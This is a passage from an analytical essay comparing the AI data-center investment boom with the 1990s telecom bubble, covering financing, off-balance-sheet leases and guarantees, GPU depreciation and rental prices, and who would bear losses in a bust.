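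Shortages can also make an eventual glut worse. A company that expects to wait years for electricity has a reason to reserve buildings and equipment well before it knows whether it will need them. If the shortage then eases, rivals' projects may all open at once. Global Crossing made a related mistake when it counted on a shortage of cable-laying ships and permits to keep competitors out.

### Paying from profits became harder in 2026

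The usual objection to the telecom comparison is that hyperscalers pay for their data centers out of profits, whereas the new carriers borrowed. Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, made this point in November 2025 when he said that AI companies had earnings and little debt, according to a table of Fed speeches by Yardeni Research (2026). But he also said at the time that if AI infrastructure came to need much more debt, leverage could increase, "and so could the losses if sentiment toward AI shifts", as quoted in Treasury Today.

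Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's September paper projects that the total will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. Their combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) would then be negative.

Other estimates are similar. Arete Research, a London firm, projected that capex would take nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper on ten large technology companies up to early 2026 found that data center builders were investing nearly as much as their operating cash flow and relying more on debt, while chipmakers still paid for expansion themselves (EconoTimes, *Data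 center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026).

The hyperscalers as a group can no longer pay for everything from current earnings with plenty left over, but they are still far from the position of the telecom startups. Unlike Global Crossing, which had no second business to pay its lenders, they get most of their cash from advertising, retail and software, and that income would continue if AI disappointed.

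### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026, included a section on borrowing for data centers, which none of the previous five editions had. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade bond issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6%. The Fed put outstanding public debt of this kind at more than $1.1 trillion and said private loans made the total hard to measure.

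The Fed then looked at promises that don't appear as debt on the balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. In *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the total from the companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of promise | The Fed's count | Cape Fear's count | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | Over $1 trillion | $1.14 trillion | As rent, once the lease begins |
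| Purchase and supply contracts | Over $2 trillion, including guarantees | $1.93 trillion | As suppliers deliver, or regardless of use if the contract is take-or-pay |
| Guarantees for other companies | Included above | $115 billion | Only if a tenant defaults, or an asset is worth less than promised |

The Fed warned that these figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. They add up many years of payments at face value, though a dollar of rent due in 2040 is a much smaller burden than a dollar of debt due now. Some of the promises also overlap. At its Louisiana campus, Meta has agreed both to pay rent and to guarantee the buildings' value when the lease ends, and Cape Fear counts both.

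Cape Fear emphasizes that guarantees of other people's borrowing make up only about 4% of the $3 trillion total. That is less reassuring about overbuilding, because companies can cancel a plan when demand weakens but still owe rent on the leases they have signed. Microsoft alone had $329 billion of leases yet to start. Much of the capacity for the next few years is already on order, regardless of how much customers end up wanting.

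The leases also help weaker companies borrow. A developer with little money of its own signs a lease with a rich tenant, then uses the promised rent to get a construction loan. The Fed noted that this lets strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong companies. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of the resulting debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole network, though that figure includes general lending to large technology companies and utilities.

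The Fed said the pace of AI investment may soon pass that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report. It added that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow for investment on this scale, at least until this year. This supports the usual objection to the telecom comparison, that hyperscalers can pay for the buildout from cash flow, but suggests the objection may not hold in the future.

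Fed Governor Michael Barr discussed the report in a speech in Milan on November 16. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), he put the "potential maximum nominal value" of the off-balance-sheet promises above $3 trillion and said that they had grown faster than recorded debt. He expected the seven companies' recorded debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it passed that level by the middle of the year. Barr's main worry was that investors might sell more heavily in a downturn because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

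Recorded debt of $800 billion is about equal to the operating cash flow that the five largest builders are likely to generate in a single year, so by that measure the group is not heavily indebted. The danger is greater for the developers, private lenders and AI laboratories that depend on these companies and are not among the Fed's seven.

### Chip guarantees compared with Lucent's loans

Lucent lent telecom startups the money to buy its own equipment. Nvidia and other suppliers mostly use investments and guarantees, which can have a similar effect. According to the Fed, GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a buyer has pledged as security for a loan. Suppose a maker promises that $100 million of chips will be worth $40 million in four years. If they are then worth only $15 million, the maker pays the remaining $25 million. The lender takes less risk, so the buyer can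 borrow more and order more chips.

In August 2026 Nvidia went much further and guaranteed up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing, with OpenAI as the tenant. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to cure a default. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. Cape Fear notes that the Fed's chart predates this guarantee, and that adding it nearly doubles the total guaranteed, to $220 billion. Nvidia had also agreed in September 2025 to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

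A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as its customers can pay their bills, whereas Lucent had to provide cash upfront. But both arrangements expose the supplier to losses when its own sales are falling. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, tenants would default, and used chips would lose value. Nvidia is better placed to survive this than Lucent was because it pays for its expansion with its own cash. But the guarantees make Nvidia's sales a less independent measure of demand for investors.

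Some of the money invested in AI laboratories can also return to the investors as revenue. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it. In the telecom boom, this kind of circular financing failed because the carriers had too few customers to repay Lucent. Anthropic's customers paid nearly all of its operating costs in the third quarter, so investors covered at most a small part. But future customers would have to pay for most of its $895 billion of commitments.

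### Oracle, CoreWeave and the credit market

Oracle and CoreWeave resemble the telecom carriers more than Microsoft or Alphabet do. Oracle has a profitable software business, but its free cash flow was about minus $10 billion in the quarter that ended in November 2025. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from lenders and shareholders within the year.

CoreWeave has no large older business to fall back on. In the third quarter of 2025, its operating profit of $52 million covered about a sixth of its $311 million in interest costs. It had $55.6 billion of signed orders, which made lenders willing to keep financing its growth. A company in this position can fail even when its chips are fully rented, if a large customer stops paying or lenders refuse to refinance its debt.

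Lenders became somewhat more cautious in autumn 2026, mainly toward riskier borrowers. According to the Fed's report, which uses data through October 28, the extra interest investors demand on high-yield bonds had risen slightly since the spring. It had barely changed for investment-grade companies, and it was still below its long-run median for corporate bonds overall. Treasury yields had risen significantly, which raises borrowing costs for everyone.

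The strain was clearer in private credit. Business development companies, funds that lend to smaller or riskier firms, hold some of the riskier data center debt, and their shares had fallen. Some funds were limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in. In a Fed survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI as a salient risk to financial stability, compared with 50% in May.

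Lenders were still financing the AI buildout, with $680 billion of debt issued by October, and the richest AI companies could borrow on nearly the same terms as in the spring. Telecom carriers, by contrast, largely lost access to credit after 2000. If credit tightened further, a neocloud that has to refinance through private lenders would be affected long before Microsoft.

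## What would an AI bust leave behind, and what would it mean for AI progress and investors?

Fiber can sit unused for years and still be useful. About 85% of American fiber was still dark, or unused, in 2005, and its owners could light it later with newer equipment at the ends. GPUs stay useful for much less time because they break down and because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Thompson wrote in Stratechery that chips "don't live on as fully-depreciated assets that can be used cheaply for ...".

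About two-thirds of a data center's cost, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, is computing equipment, the part that ages fastest. Most large technology companies write it off over five to six years, according to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), an investment research note. The remaining third pays mainly for the building and its power supply, and Amy Hood of Microsoft puts the life of data center space and power at 15 to 20 years.

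Suppose a company spends $100 on a site, with $60 going to chips that it writes off evenly over five years and $40 to building and power that it writes off over 20. Customers then fail to appear, and the site sits idle for three years.

| What the $100 bought | Chips after three years | Building and power after three years | Total book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, chips written off over 5 years | $24 | $34 | $58 |
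| Data center, chips written off over 3 years | $0 | $34 | $34 |
| A single asset lasting 25 years | | | $88 |

After five idle years, the data center would be worth $30 and the longer-lived asset $80. An owner who builds fiber five years before it is needed loses some interest and a fifth of the asset's value, but an owner who buys GPUs that early has to buy them again.

### Why market value can fall faster than book value

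A chip's book value falls by the same amount each year, but its market value depends on the rent it can still earn after running costs, which can change within weeks. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to power, house and maintain, so it earns $2. If the rent falls by a third, its earnings halve. At a rent of $1, the chip is worth almost nothing to its owner, although it still works. If a shortage instead raises the rent from $3 by a third, its earnings rise by half.

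In a bust, many owners would sell at once, including some lenders who had never run a data center. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion debt deal that Elon Musk's xAI signed in June 2025. If xAI defaults, its lenders can take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it out until they recover the loan. McNulty doubts that they would want to. About 9% of data center GPUs fail each year, a figure based on Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model. Without repairs or replacements, a quarter of the chips would be out of use after three years. Keeping a cluster productive also takes a team that knows its quirks, and that team may have left.

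Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) found that banks and investors valued Nvidia's chips lower than Nvidia did. The resale guarantees that make loans against these chips possible could also spread losses in a bust. TradeIdea's *The GPU Debt Trap* (2026) points out that when chip prices fall, the lender's collateral loses value and the guarantor owes more at the same time.

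### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the companies' accounts are too optimistic even without a bust. *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) explains that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle write off their Nvidia chips over five to six years, while Burry puts the chips' economic life at two to three. In November 2025 he estimated that the longer schedules would understate the companies' depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*, this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta by 2028.

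Spread over six years, $60 of chips costs $10 a year. Over three years it costs $20 a year. The total is the same, so a longer life only moves the expense into later years. But while a company buys more chips every year, the flattering effect continues, because the latest and largest purchases are always the ones with most of their cost still to come. When purchases stop growing, the postponed expense catches up. In a bust that would happen just as revenue disappointed. (Burry's estimate also predates the spending plans of 2026, so if he is right about useful lives, $176 billion is probably too low.)

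Burry goes too far in calling the use of longer depreciation lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *The Capex Cycle* notes that companies disclose the lives they assume, so any analyst who disagrees can redo the calculation, whereas WorldCom hid ordinary running costs by recording them as investments. Depreciation doesn't change how much cash a company has already spent, but it does change the profit investors use to value its shares. The Deep Dive reports that company filings show several increases in the assumed lives.

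Michael Burry expects AI chips to have short useful lives mainly because Nvidia releases new ones every 12 to 18 months (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). But owners have a reason to keep running an old chip while its rental income covers power, space and staff, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space. According to Duprey, older chips still do some work economically, such as answering users' requests, adapting existing models and research.

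### What older chips earned in 2026

The H100 is the best test so far. Nvidia released it in September 2022, so it passed Burry's three-year limit in 2025. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, puts its rent on the trading platform Ornn at $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, 22% more than a month earlier. That was about half the rent of the much newer B200. A company that depreciates chips over six years would value a four-year-old chip at a third of its original cost, which doesn't look inflated for a chip that rents for this much.

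By late November H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to 樊. But these rents reflect a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what the chips would rent for in a glut. 정 attributes the September rise to companies that couldn't get newer chips and rented H100s instead. Tight credit may also have contributed, perhaps because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips rent old ones. The H100 had also lost value earlier. *The Capex Cycle* cites estimates that the rent of a leading chip fell by around 70% after 2023.

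Nvidia said in August that it expected supply to stay tight until at least the end of its 2028 financial year, according to Duprey. But late in November the market for newer chips turned. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected the first signs:

- SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12.
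- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older type. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, compared with a market rate of $6.53.
- On Ornn's index, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November.

These falls followed a steep rise. Even SpaceX's $5 is more than the $4.56 that H200s fetched in early September, and B200 rents were still 48% above their late-August level.

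Falling prices on longer contracts are more worrying for owners, since these prices reflect what renters expect chips to be worth in later years. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, said he had signed leases of three to five years at 20% below October's average. Burry replied that if the reports were true, the fall had only just begun.

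财联社 gives several causes. A new American export rule left extra chips in the US market, borrowing had become more expensive, and construction delays had reduced demand for chips. Delays can reduce that demand even when a company has many customers, because it won't rent or buy GPUs it has nowhere to plug in. But J.P. Morgan estimated in June that supply would also grow, with shipments of AI chips rising from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

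Burry's estimate of two to three years was too short for the H100. Rents around 2030 will determine whether five or six years is right for a chip bought at 2026 prices. The drop in multi-year contracts is the first evidence in Burry's favor.

### Hobart's reply, and what others could reuse

Byrne Hobart, who co-wrote *Boom*, has answered Thompson's worry about short-lived chips, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025). He argues that power plants take much longer to build than chips, and that gas turbine makers can hold customers to their orders even if enthusiasm for AI fades. A bust might therefore leave behind abundant cheap electricity, which would lower the cost of running AI models, so owners could keep using old GPUs long after accountants had written them off.

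The last step is weaker than it seems because electricity is a small part of what renters pay. An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws somewhat more than a kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses roughly 10 cents of electricity an hour, about 3% of its September rent. Halving the price of power would save the owner about 5 cents an hour, which would determine whether the chip was worth running only if rents had already fallen almost to running costs.

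Hobart's argument is stronger as a point about space. When power connections are scarce, an owner has to remove old chips to make room for new ones that earn more per megawatt, but with spare power the owner can run both. The contracts with turbine makers are less reassuring, because they bind a developer near bankruptcy much less firmly than a hyperscaler.

If demand for AI fell so far that nobody wanted the chips at any price, the electricity would still have plenty of other uses, but how cheap it would be depends on the kind of plant. Bankruptcy can wipe out the cost of building a plant but not the cost of its fuel, so even a buyer who got a gas plant for almost nothing would still have to pay for gas. Thompson therefore hopes most for solar and nuclear power, which cost little to run once they are built.

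How easily others could reuse the power infrastructure also depends on its location. A power plant built for a remote campus helps other customers only if transmission lines can carry its output to them. Grid connections near cities are easier to reuse. According to Marciniak, data centers west of London contributed to a grid capacity shortage so severe that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, data centers used 22% of all electricity in 2024. If some data centers in places like these closed, homes and factories could use the freed capacity almost at once.

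Chip factories could make processors for phones, cars and ordinary servers, though probably not enough of them to replace lost AI orders at the same prices. Their equipment also ages. The factories' value to the United States may be partly strategic, since Thompson's original concern was dependence on Taiwan. Know-how would last longest. Engineers would still know how to build large clusters, and anyone with a copy of a trained model could keep using it. But people could use this know-how without buying it, so the investors who paid for it would get nothing back from it.

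### Cheaper chips for small developers, slower growth for the largest models

A surplus would help people who need a modest amount of computing. At SpaceX's asking price, a startup renting 1,000 H200s would save about $13 million a year compared with the market rate. There may be more such offers. Brokers told The Information that some AI developers seemed to have committed to more servers than they could use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Small companies and universities could run existing models, adapt them and do experiments they can't afford in a shortage. But the low prices wouldn't last as long as they did in fiber. Bandwidth stayed cheap for most of a decade because the fiber didn't age, while a surplus of GPUs would shrink every year unless someone bought new ones.

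Companies training the most capable models need clusters larger than any they have used before, and they could not assemble one from idle chips scattered among dozens of bankrupt owners. Prices for small and large clusters were already moving in opposite directions in November 2026. When Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut for small clusters, he added that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising, as 财联社 reports.

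After 2001, internet companies could grow for years on networks that already existed, and traffic kept doubling while carriers laid little new cable. Hobart notes that investors shunned internet startups for years after the crash, but Mark Zuckerberg could still start Facebook in a dorm room, whereas nobody can train a leading AI model that way. He therefore worries more about a funding freeze than about debt, and thinks AI progress would stop abruptly if large investors gave up on it.

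A bust could slow AI progress without stopping it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At the lower growth rate, two years of both would have the same effect as multiplying training computing by 128 (16 from larger training runs times 8 from better algorithms). If a bust froze the size of training runs but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the two-year gain would be eightfold.

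This rough calculation could err in either direction. A freeze would probably slow the search for better algorithms too, because researchers need computing to run their experiments. But companies could move chips from other work to training, and Nvidia's newer chips would still do more per dollar. The richest companies could also keep building from their own cash flow. A slump would then leave fewer companies at the frontier, and the cuts would fall hardest on laboratories that depend on outside money. Training is an obvious cut for them because, as Marciniak notes, a developer has to pay for it before knowing what the model will earn.

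### Who would lose money, and who could buy cheaply

Companies would spend more than $10 trillion on AI infrastructure if they carried out all their plans, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Boom May Be Sowing Seeds of Another Financial Crisis* (2026). The money comes from cash flow, shares, bonds, private loans, leases and guarantees, so a bust would affect many people who have never bought a technology stock.

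Shareholders would lose first, and some already have. By November 22, Nvidia's shares had fallen by nearly half from their October high, according to 樊, though part of the fall followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since returned. CoreWeave's shares and bonds both fell in October, despite its large backlog of orders. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called this one of the deepest crises of confidence in the buildout so far. The fall in the bonds means investors doubted both the company's growth and its ability to repay its debts.

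Banks have been trying to pass on some of the risk. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in August a group led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt tied to a Texas data center that Anthropic had leased. The debt was rated junk even though Google was backing the project. If the sale succeeded, bond investors would bear any losses that would otherwise have fallen on the banks.

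Suppliers would lose sales and might have to pay out on their guarantees. The bank Mizuho estimated that if Nvidia cut its prices by 4% to 13%, Nvidia's earnings per share in financial year 2029 would fall by about 6% to 18%, according to 财联社. The effect on landlords would depend on their leases. SpaceX's tenants can leave on 90 days' notice, so a drop in demand would reduce its rental income within a quarter. An owner with a 15-year lease would keep receiving rent for as long as the tenant could pay.

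Utilities could pass some of their losses on to households. A study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak cites, found that data centers were paying their full share of costs under existing rates. But it estimated that the generation and transmission needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill. If data centers closed, fewer customers would be left to share that cost.

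Utilities and infrastructure funds might also benefit. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that a crash like the fiber bust could let them buy assets cheaply. Hyperscalers with cash could do the same. The bargains would differ from those of 2002, though. The buyer who paid $18 million for 360networks' $850 million cable could wait years for traffic, but a buyer of used GPUs would need customers almost immediately, so long-term investors would do better with land, buildings and grid connections.

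Ordinary savers have more at stake than in 2000. The ten largest companies make up 40.7% of the S&P 500, up from about 27% in 2000, according to *The Capex Cycle*, so an index fund is now partly a bet on AI spending. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* advises investors to add up their AI exposure across all their holdings and to rethink what counts as diversification. It also recommends active fund management, which J.P. Morgan sells, but adding up exposure is sound advice because someone who owns an index fund, corporate bonds and a private credit fund may be exposed to the same data center through all three.

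All of these losses could happen even if AI succeeds. As Mihaljevic argues, competition can pass the gains to companies that use the infrastructure but didn't pay to build it. Shareholders can also lose money if they paid too much for a company's future profits, even if the company survives and its products sell. Cisco, which made routers that directed internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Its shares then fell 89% and didn't return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.
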